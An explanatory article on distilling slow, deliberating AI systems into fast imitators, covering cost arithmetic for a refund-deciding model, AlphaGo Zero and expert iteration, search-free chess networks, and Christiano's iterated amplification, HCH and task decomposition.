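# Copying slow, deliberating AI systems and teams of AIs into fast imitators

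## What it means to copy a slow reasoner into a fast one

In machine learning, distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another model or procedure. Developers use it mainly to save time and money. A system that thinks at length before it acts tends to give good but expensive answers, and a distilled copy can give similar answers for much less. How similar the answers are, and on which questions, depends a good deal on the copy's training data.

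An online shop might use a language model to handle refund requests. Each request comes with the customer's message, the account details and the delivery record. The model writes a few pages of analysis, comparing the claim with the delivery record and working out which of the shop's rules applies. Then it picks one of four actions: pay, refuse, ask for a photograph, or pass the case to a member of staff. The shop logs the requests, analyses and actions. After some months, it trains another model on the logged requests and actions, leaving out the analyses. The new model reads a request and names an action immediately.

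The model that writes the analysis is the slow system, and the model that learned from the log is the imitator, called the "student" in much of the literature. Deliberation is any computation between receiving a request and choosing an action. The slow system could also be a team, in which one model reads the delivery record, another finds the rule and a third looks for mistakes. The imitator's training data would still be a column of requests and a column of actions.

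### What each of them costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the network makes one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. A pass can take in a whole request but produces only one token. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. If that reasoning is 2,000 tokens long, it takes about 2,000 passes, and each pass can draw on all the text so far. The imitator gets only one pass, so it cannot take longer over a hard request.

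Suppose, using invented round figures, that a request is 1,000 tokens long, an analysis is 2,000 tokens and an action is one token, and that a million tokens cost $1 to read and $10 to write. Over a million actions, the slow system costs $1,000 for reading, $20,000 for writing analyses and $10 for writing actions, for a total of $21,010. An imitator of the same size skips the analyses and costs $1,010. If the slow system writes 100 tokens a second, each customer waits 20 seconds, and a million decisions made one after another take about 231 days. An imitator that needs a tenth of a second per decision takes a little over a day.

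Making the copy also costs money. If the shop had no log and had to buy 50,000 fresh decisions from the slow system, it would pay about $1,050 for them and perhaps another $450 for the training run. The imitator saves two cents per action, so the shop would break even after 75,000 actions. A shop that rewrites its refund rules every month would need that many actions every month to break even. The percentage saved also shrinks as requests get longer, because both models have to process them. With requests of 20,000 tokens, the imitator would cost half as much as the slow system instead of a twentieth.

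In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) estimates that a large language model that writes out its reasoning takes 0.5 to 5 seconds per decision, while a specialised model that answers directly takes 10 to 70 milliseconds. The language model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. These are rough figures from a practitioner's guide drafted with the help of language models, and Roitman warns that the gaps depend on model size, hardware and input length. Differences in model size make the figures harder to interpret, because they combine the saving from using a smaller model with the saving from skipping the written reasoning.

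### A smaller model, or fewer steps

An imitator can be cheap because it is a smaller network, so that each token costs less. It can also be cheap because it writes fewer tokens, at whatever size. Suppose the shop can get a small model at a tenth of the price per token. A million actions then cost:

| | Writes the analysis first | Goes straight to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | $21,010 | $1,010 |
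| Small model | $2,101 | $101 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right reduces the compute by a factor of about 208. Shrinking the model accounts for a factor of 10, and leaving out the analysis accounts for a factor of about 21. We can learn little from the combined ratio alone about whether a network can do without its deliberation. The word "distillation" is used for both changes. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the technique, describes it as the transfer of knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one, and a model can be cumbersome for reasons other than its size.

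Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, obtained the two savings in separate experiments. They tested the smaller copy on images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units (artificial neurons) each made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match the larger network's outputs. The ordinary training included no safeguard against overfitting, so part of that improvement may come from a weak baseline.

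In a speech recognition experiment, averaging the predictions of ten networks of identical design classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly, against 58.9% for a single network with ordinary training. Another single network of the same design and size, trained to match the average, reached 60.8%. It kept most of the improvement while running only one network instead of ten.

I would be careful about stretching this result to the refund model, though.

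The ten speech networks worked independently of one another. In a written analysis, however, each step can depend on the one before, so the imitator has to fit a long chain of steps into the fixed depth of one pass.

### What the imitator sees

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each available action. Both refund models are policies in this sense. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for the action and $z$ for the analysis in between. The slow system's policy is then

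$$\pi_{\text{slow}}(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(z \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, z).$$

The system's overall chance of taking action $a$ is the average of the chances that each analysis it might write leads to $a$, weighted by how likely the system is to write that analysis.

In answer-only distillation, the imitator is trained on situations and final answers, so its target is the left side of the equation. In trace distillation, it is also trained to write out the intermediate reasoning, so its target is the pair of factors on the right. Two slow systems could reason quite differently and still choose the same actions with the same probabilities. Their answer-only training sets would then be indistinguishable, and the data would not favor either way of reasoning in the imitator.

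Whether an imitator trains on traces or only on answers also determines how it can save compute. An imitator trained on traces still writes an analysis, so it belongs in the left column of the table. It saves compute by being smaller or by writing less, and it can still use many passes. An answer-only imitator can move to the right column, where it has only one pass. Success with trace distillation is therefore weak evidence that a single pass can replace deliberation, and failure of answer-only distillation is weak evidence about how well imitators that write out their reasoning would do.

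Answer-only data might record only the slow system's final choice, such as "refuse", or it might record the probabilities behind it, such as 55% for refusal and 40% for a photograph. Hinton and colleagues trained on probabilities because those given to wrong answers carry information about how a model generalises. For example, an image classifier might give a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. In one test, they removed every 3 from the examples on which a small digit network learned to match a large one. After they raised a single number, the small network's built-in bias towards answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose the size of that correction by looking at test performance, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the small network had learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3 from the large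 network's probabilities for images of other digits.

### Where the ideas come from

The distinction between fast and slow thinking comes from psychology, where the contrast between quick, effortless thought and slower, effortful thought has been prominent since the 1960s (*Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*). The two are now popularly called System 1 and System 2. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) applied these labels to game-playing programs, using System 1 for a network that picks a move without lookahead and System 2 for a search through possible continuations. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, draws much the same parallel but acknowledges that nobody knows how similar the artificial and human processes are.

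The psychological side of the analogy is disputed. System 1 is described as fast, unconscious, automatic and effortless, among other traits, and System 2 as the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, object that nobody has shown that these traits occur together. Six either/or traits allow 64 combinations, as *Dual Process Theory* points out, but a strict division into two types allows only two of them. Defenders reply that the theory needs just one defining contrast, and Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a contrast correlated with nothing else predicts nothing. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, still list the problem as open.

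A single contrast between fast and slow is enough for AI systems, provided that "slow" means only that a system spends more computation before it answers. A slow system in this sense costs more to run, but it need not be conscious, and its answers can still be wrong. One account that Türkoğlu and Demir describe fits language models rather well. It treats slow thinking as the repeated, conscious use of fast mechanisms. Without the word "conscious", this roughly describes a chain of thought, in which the same network runs repeatedly on its own output.

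The engineering ideas have separate origins. Hinton and colleagues named distillation, and they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with having already compressed a group of models into one. Anthony and colleagues added a feedback loop in expert iteration, where a network learns from a search and then guides the next one. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), generalised the search step as amplification, which uses a model many times inside a larger procedure that answers better than one call to the model. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising his proposal, describes game search as amplifying a network, and the network that learns to predict the search's result as a distillation of it. A later explainer, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research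 Agenda*, describes the product of each distillation as a "faster but slightly weaker AI", though "slightly" is a hope about the design and the explainer gives no measurement to support it.

### Two questions

Anthony and colleagues say that how fast their method learns depends on two quantities. The gap between the fast network and the slow expert limits how much the next network can improve, and how closely that next network matches the expert determines how much of that improvement it achieves. Both quantities are much harder to measure outside board games.

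When no single model in the shop's team can settle a disputed claim, copying the team makes sense only if the models can settle it together. Dividing the work might let them do that, but the models might also pass a misreading of the delivery record from one to the next until it reaches the decision.

An imitator can match most of a slow system's decisions without learning the rule behind them. Suppose a shop's slow system refuses claims that the delivery record contradicts, and most such claims in the log come from accounts less than a month old. An imitator could fit the log by comparing each claim with the record, or nearly as well by checking the age of the account. The two rules usually pick the same action, so the shop's accuracy figures barely differ between them. But the age rule would approve a false claim from a customer of ten years and refuse a true one from a new customer.

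## Copying game-tree search into a neural network

Copying a slow system into a fast one, and then repeating the process, has worked most clearly in board games, because a program can play millions of games against itself and count its wins. The rules fix what every move does, and each game ends with a result. By contrast, a shop that uses a model to decide refunds may never find out whether the model refused the right customers.

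The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero (2017), Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started from random play, used no human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its slow system is a search through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The same network is also the imitator, because it is trained to predict the moves the search will select.

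### One training cycle

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave the network two outputs. For a position $s$, it returns a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest value of

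$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for that move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times simulations have taken the move, and the sum totals these counts over all moves $b$ in the position. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, for moves with a high probability and few visits. Early simulations therefore mostly follow the network's suggestions, and later ones depend more on the averages.

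When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds the position and runs the network on it once. It stores the network's move probabilities with the position and uses the network's value to update the averages and counts along the path. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the score given by the rules instead.

After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts at the current position into probabilities:

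$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visits. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. Silver and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to vary the positions, and close to 0 after that. They also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position so that the search might try any move.

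The program picks a move according to $\pi$ and carries on until the game ends. Each position then goes into the training data with its $\pi$ and with the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared error pulls the value towards the actual result. The sum over moves is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The last term is regularisation, which discourages overfitting by adding a small penalty for large parameters, scaled by the constant $c$.

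The new network then guides the next round of searches if it passes a test. Silver and colleagues had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search, and promoted the new one only if it won more than 55% of them.

### A position with three moves

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.60, move B 0.30 and move C 0.10. Let $c_{\text{puct}}$ be 2, and suppose simulations through the moves return average values of 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.16 for C. After 100 simulations, with 60 visits to A, 30 to B and 10 to C, the three bonuses all lie between 0.18 and 0.20, because the visits so far have matched the network's probabilities. B has the best average, so the next simulation goes to B. B's bonus then shrinks as its visits pile up, and the other moves get an occasional turn. After 1,600 simulations, the (invented) counts might be:

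| Move | Network's probability | Average value | Visits | Bonus | Target, $\tau=1$ | Target, $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1,152 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.16 | 48 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The average and bonus now add up to 0.32 for every move, so the search is in balance. The network gave A twice the probability of B, but the new target at $\tau = 1$ gives B almost three times the probability of A. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 1.06 before training and would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the target exactly. If the network's value for the position was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error adds 0.64 to the loss.

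This is answer-only distillation, with probabilities as the answers. The network trains on the numbers 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03, but not on the continuations that made the search switch from A to B.

### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same cycle, called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. They used a 9×9 board and, by their own estimate, about 100,000 times less training computation than AlphaGo Zero. Their experiments are useful because they separately measured steps that AlphaGo Zero combined.

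The experiment began with a plain tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move, judging positions by playing random games to the end. One network learned to predict the search's chosen move, and another learned to match its visit counts. Both missed the search's choice about 47% of the time, yet the network trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) Training on visit counts penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two moves of similar quality, so it puts more weight on the positions where the choice matters.

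Anthony and colleagues then collected 300,000 more positions from the network's own games and used the search to label them. Training on these positions added 120 Elo. With a single pass, the network was now about as strong as the 10,000-simulation search it was trained to copy, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

The search used as the teacher was weak, though, and it soon became stronger than the network again. Guided by the network, the search won 97% of games against its original version, whereas doubling the original's number of simulations won only 56%. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, a small drawback compared with the improvement in play. As training continued, later networks comfortably beat earlier searches. The final search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program, at equal numbers of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten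 times as many. Stronger versions of MoHex existed but were not available for the comparison.

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that makes moves from won games more likely and uses no search. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, and its results varied little from run to run. REINFORCE has to discover good plans through the network's own play, whereas search can find strong sequences of moves that the network would rarely try.

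### Why the cycle improves the network

A search can usually improve on the network that guides it, because it checks the network's initial estimates against positions further down the tree. Those positions are often easier to judge, and the search averages over many of them, which limits the effect of a single bad evaluation. Training the network to match the search's results also corrects its estimates for similar positions, so the next search starts from better estimates.

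The final results of games correct errors that the network and the search share. If both overrated some attack, the program would keep losing games with it, and training to reduce the squared error between predicted and actual results would lower the value the network assigns to it. Few tasks outside games provide a comparable final result.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of its training. AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that improved each time a stronger network replaced the one guiding it, whereas the human games were a fixed set of examples.

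The improvement may eventually stop. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a fixed point at which the network can no longer learn how the search will change its probabilities. This could happen because the search no longer changes them, which would mean the network has absorbed everything the search could find. The search might also still change them, but in ways that depend on details too intricate for the network to work out in one pass.

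AlphaGo Zero looks like a case of intricate details. After 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, a larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move without search. If the Elo formula held over a gap that wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

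The gap somewhat overstates what copying lost, because the five-second searches were about twelve times as long as those in training. The network was therefore compared with a stronger player than the one it had learned to imitate. Within two years of AlphaGo Fan's 2015 win over the European champion Fan Hui, the network alone was only 89 points behind that program, which had spread its search over 176 graphics processors.

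AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, though human beginners learn them early. A plausible reason is that a player works out how a ladder ends by following it stone by stone, and a single distant stone can reverse the outcome, so the general look of the position is a poor guide.

### Buying strength in training instead of search

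Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 Hex networks with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero's method, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, he tested snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position in the tree. For every tenfold increase in training computation, he could cut the computation used during play by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, down to a single node, where hardly any search is left. At that rate, a network trained with a hundred times as much computation could use a single node and match the weaker network searching about 225.

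Whether this trade saves compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Let $C$ be the original training compute and $D$ the compute expected for all future play without the extra training. Training with ten times the compute changes the total from $C + D$ to $10C + D/15$, which is smaller only if $D$ is more than about 9.6 times $C$.

Jones had expected computation during play to help much more than the same amount of computation during training. His explanation for the result is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions it might encounter. A shop with a million similar refund requests can spread the computation used in training across all of them, but a program facing one strange position doesn't benefit from better moves in other positions.

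Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search in Hex, a game simple enough on a 9×9 board that a network with 500,000 parameters could play it perfectly without search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but it credits the exchange between training and search to Jones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) still cites him for it. I would not assume that the factor of 15 holds in chess or Go.

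### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests this copying in chess with a fixed teacher, the leading engine Stockfish 16. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. Ruoss and colleagues then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

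To choose a move, the network scores every legal move separately and plays the best one, so a typical position takes about 30 passes. That is more than one pass, but the network never tries out the opponent's replies. In a tournament with other programs, the ratings were:

| Program | Network's move probabilities only | Network scores each move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
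| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

AlphaZero and Leela, an open-source program built on the same ideas, used 400 simulations per move in the last column. Stockfish, the teacher, is rated 412 Elo points above the largest network, so it would take about 91% of the points in a match between them. Memorisation cannot explain how well the network did, since nearly every game soon reaches positions outside the training data.

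The same network earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, a level that Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster. Its rating against other programs there was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours to think.

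The network also had help from Stockfish in finishing some won games. It gave every forced win a value of about 100%, however many moves away mate was, so it could switch between winning plans without completing one. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the position and choose among them. The network also needed a special check for draws by repetition, but only because its input left out the game's history. A longer input could supply that history, but choosing a plan and sticking to it is harder for a policy that starts afresh on every move.

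Making the network deeper helped only up to a point. Small versions with equal numbers of parameters solved 79.5% of chess puzzles when they had 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

A neural network can make some judgments well in a single pass. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position where a network finds the only move that holds a fortress (a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break) and correctly rates the position as a draw. A search of limited depth can struggle with a fortress because nothing in the moves it examines shows that the stronger side's extra pieces are useless.

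### Results from 2026

Recent work still finds that chess networks play much worse without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a network without search and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from the full one reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, still below the full network's rating of about 3,114 with 10,000.

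Better networks have also been used to improve engines that search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a new network design that added more than 100 Elo to Leela, and versions of Leela with that design beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. With search, Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 on an April 2026 list quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks, used without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, though five games against one player are weak evidence of its level.

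Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is the wrong way to train a network that will play without one. A sacrifice that is the best move for a player who can calculate the follow-up may be a blunder for one who will miss it. When the network plays alone, its mistakes also lead to positions that the search would have avoided.

Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network trained to predict a search's visit counts and had it play itself without search, using one pass per move. Training raised the probability of moves that improved its estimated chances of winning, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four. Playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Evidence they cite suggests that the network could already look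 ahead to some extent, but the extra training did not make it a substitute for search.

Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in games. Ruoss and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their network solved 95.4% of puzzles, close to the 95.6% solved by AlphaZero with search, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. A position set as a puzzle is known to contain something to find, but a game also requires sound moves in all the positions that don't.

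The original network had come close to solving the newly solved puzzles. In 71% of its failures, the right move was already its second choice. The extra training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. A network that learns from its own games gets no feedback on moves it never plays, but a search can still reach them because the exploration bonus for an untried move grows with every simulation of other moves.

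## Dividing a task among many limited helpers

Unlike a line of chess moves, a refund claim can't be played through to the end, but a shop can break it into smaller questions, such as whether the parcel arrived and which rule applies, and decide once it has the answers. Researchers call this decomposition. It might let a team do what no member can do alone, provided that some helper can answer each subquestion and someone can combine the answers.

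A helper here may be a single call to a language model or a person with fifteen minutes to work. Each helper sees only its own subquestion, works on it briefly and keeps no memory of it afterwards.

### Getting more out of a weak question-answerer

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) precisely defines amplification for a system $A$ that answers questions. Someone receives a question $Q$ and may consult $A$ as often as they like, along with any other tools, until a time limit runs out. Their answer at that point is $A^+(Q)$, and $A^+$ is the amplified system.

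In his example, $A$ is asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and answers that it doesn't know. The person asks $A$ how to measure solubility, and $A$ replies that it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. With two more questions, the person gets figures of 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar per litre, compares them, and reports that sugar is about six times as soluble. $A$ already had both figures but had not compared them.

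The person could hand the planning to another copy of $A$. In the simplest scheme, one copy reads the question and writes a hint, and a second copy answers the question after reading the hint. In a more elaborate scheme, a leader creates helpers and asks them questions, and the helpers may create helpers of their own.

Christiano requires only that the slow procedure, $A^+$, give better answers than the fast one, $A$. He imagines an $A$ that answers in one second and an $A^+$ that may take a day, enough time for 86,400 calls to $A$ one after another.

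### How far repeated amplification could go

One round of amplification might help only slightly, so what matters is where many rounds could lead. Christiano fixes a class of policies $\mathcal{A}$ that are cheap enough to run, such as all networks with ten layers. He writes $A \succeq B$ when we would be at least as happy with $A$ as with $B$ in any situation likely to arise. A policy $C$ is then reachable from $A$ if there is a chain of policies in $\mathcal{A}$, starting at $A_0 = A$ and ending at $A_n = C$, with

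$$A_i^+ \succeq A_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each link stands for one round of amplifying and copying. The amplified system $A_i^+$ is usually too slow to belong to $\mathcal{A}$, so the next policy in the chain is a fast one that is no better than $A_i^+$. Ideally, every policy in $\mathcal{A}$ would be reachable from a policy that does nothing.

The definition requires only that a suitable chain exist. Chris Leong pointed out in a comment on the essay that amplifying the better of two policies may give the worse result. A developer who keeps the best available copy after each round could therefore miss a chain that runs through a weaker copy.

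An obstruction is a barrier that no chain can cross. It splits $\mathcal{A}$ into $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ such that amplifying a policy in $\mathcal{L}$ never produces anything as good as a policy in $\mathcal{H}$. Christiano gives an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random function from strings of bits to a single bit. The only way to find the function's value for a string is to read the string to the person at one bit per second and hear the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts $N$ seconds, no copy of the person can hear all of a string of $N+1$ bits, so the team can't find the function's value for that string. More copies don't help, because the values for long strings don't follow from the values for short ones.

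Losing the function is harmless if it is just noise, but worrying if it encodes a useful skill. For example, an experienced claims handler may recognise fraud after reading a whole file, without being able to explain how. If each page went to a different copy of that handler, no copy could use this skill, and the copies would have to work out from scratch which signs indicate fraud.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

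Repeatedly amplifying a person, rather than a weak program, leads to an idealised tree of copies of that person. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for the post's title.

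The tree is useful only if Hugh uses it sensibly. If he passes every question on unchanged, so does each copy, and nobody ever answers. A commenter on the post describes a strategy that does terminate, using a mathematical conjecture as the example. Hugh sees that he could prove the conjecture if he had three lemmas, so he asks a separate copy to prove each one. A copy may split its lemma again, until some copy receives a statement it can prove on its own. Each copy then returns its proof to whoever asked for it, or it can report that it made no progress.

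HCH may be ambiguous even when Hugh is fully specified. The definition requires only that the machine's answers match what Hugh would say after consulting the machine, and more than one set of answers may fit. Christiano accepts this and would not rely on a method to find a good set on its own. If the questions always get smaller until Hugh can answer them alone, only one set fits.

HCH also helps identify the limits of amplification. If the unlimited tree can't do a task, no number of rounds with Hugh as the coordinator will produce a policy that can. A real system would replace the perfect copies with a trained predictor, and Christiano notes that such a system can't be more capable than its predictor.

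The tree grows quickly. If each helper asks $b$ subquestions and there are $d$ levels below the top, the number of helpers is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

Each extra level multiplies the total by roughly $b$. At two cents per call, about the price of one written analysis in the refund example, a single question would cost:

| Subquestions per helper | 2 levels below the top | 5 levels | 9 levels |
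|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 calls, $0.14 | 63 calls, $1.26 | 1,023 calls, $20 |
| 3 | 13 calls, $0.26 | 364 calls, $7.28 | 29,524 calls, $590 |
| 10 | 111 calls, $2.22 | 111,111 calls, $2,222 | 1.1 billion calls, $22 million |

The bottom right cell is a case that a reader put to Christiano, with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. With people instead of model calls, it needs about three million years of labour. The work can finish in days if everyone asks all ten questions at once, but it takes the full three million years if each question depends on the previous answer, because only one person can work at a time.

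Christiano guessed that this tree might roughly be able to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he admitted that most people were less optimistic. The same reader objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Storing answers would avoid some of the computation, because different branches often need the same lemma. Distillation avoids more. If a trained model replaces everything below the first level, answering a question takes one call to the coordinator and $b$ calls to the model, regardless of the size of the tree the model has learned to imitate.

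### Comparing two transit systems

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives a less artificial example of a city deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A developer could train a model to imitate planners, but planners' judgments may be far from the best possible. Training on how transit systems actually turned out would mean waiting about ten years for each new data point.

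A coordinator could instead ask helpers to compare how useful the designs would be, compare their costs and look for risks. Each of these tasks splits further. To compare usefulness, one helper identifies groups of travellers whom a design would serve especially well or badly, another forecasts ridership, and a third estimates delays. The ridership forecast splits into measuring current use, correcting the measurements and projecting them forward. To estimate construction costs, one helper finds comparable projects and another works out how this project differs from them. None of these helpers needs to read the whole design document.

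Combining the helpers' answers takes judgment as well as arithmetic. Suppose the helpers report, in invented figures, that a tram would cost $1.2 billion more to build than a bus network but $60 million less per year to maintain. Over 30 years, the tram saves $1.8 billion in maintenance, so it looks $600 million cheaper. But if the city discounts future money at 5% a year, those savings are worth about $920 million today, and the bus network is about $280 million cheaper. The two cost the same at a discount rate just under 3%.

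A helper can look up interest rates, but how much the city should care about its residents 30 years from now is a question of values. So is how to weigh faster journeys for commuters against a first connection for an isolated district. Christiano and colleagues intend the model to learn such judgments from the coordinator. Whether it would learn them correctly is a separate problem from whether the task can be divided.

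Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answers are worth training on, so the division can be inefficient. The copies can work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel need not be a problem. They also have no careers or rivalries to protect, which removes one common reason organisations of people fail.

Small improvements add up only if the copying preserves them. If each round of amplification multiplies some measure of quality by 1.1, the new model must retain more than about 91% of the amplified system's quality to improve on the previous model. The subanswers must also help on balance. A confident but mistaken ridership forecast could leave the coordinator worse off than a quick guess. The harm from an omitted question is harder to notice. If nobody asks whether the tunnel will flood, every answer in the tree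 can be correct and the recommendation still wrong. The instruction to search for risks gives some protection against such omissions.

Christiano and colleagues offer the transit case as an illustration and did not test it. Their experiments used algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written method for dividing them, and they say the results do not show whether people can divide real tasks. They also acknowledge that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

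### Summaries, and what they lose

A text too long for one helper can be split into passages and summarised in stages. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, until only one was left. This made training easier to supervise, because a person could judge the summary of a passage without reading the whole book. People who had read the books rated the final summaries out of 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% received a 5. Most scored lower, and many read more like lists of events than stories.

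A summary is especially risky when its writer doesn't know what it will be used for. Suppose a delivery record reads "signed for by a neighbour at number 14", and a helper shortens this to "delivered and signed for". The summary is accurate and would be enough to settle most claims. But if the customer lives at number 12 and says that her neighbour has moved away, the helper who reads her message needs the missing words to decide the case. It sees only the summary, which leaves them out because the helper who wrote it had no reason to think they mattered.

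Repeated summarising makes it more likely that an important detail will be lost. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 51% chance of surviving three. Details that matter only in combination are even harder to preserve. Two claims from different accounts may look innocent until someone notices that they use the same photograph. 1,000 claims form 499,500 possible pairs, and a helper who summarises 50 of the claims can't know which details will match something in another batch.

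The usual remedy is to keep the original text and pass along pointers, which are references that let a later helper open it. Christiano included pointers in his more elaborate amplification schemes. They help only when the later helper suspects that something is missing, and a summary that seems complete gives the helper no reason to check the original.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, applies this idea to long texts. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's input. The model writes code to search the text, cut out pieces, call a language model on each piece and store the results in other variables. The original text stays intact, so the model can go back to it after learning what to look for. In the main tests with GPT-5, the recursion went only one level deep, and the helpers were calls to a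 smaller model.

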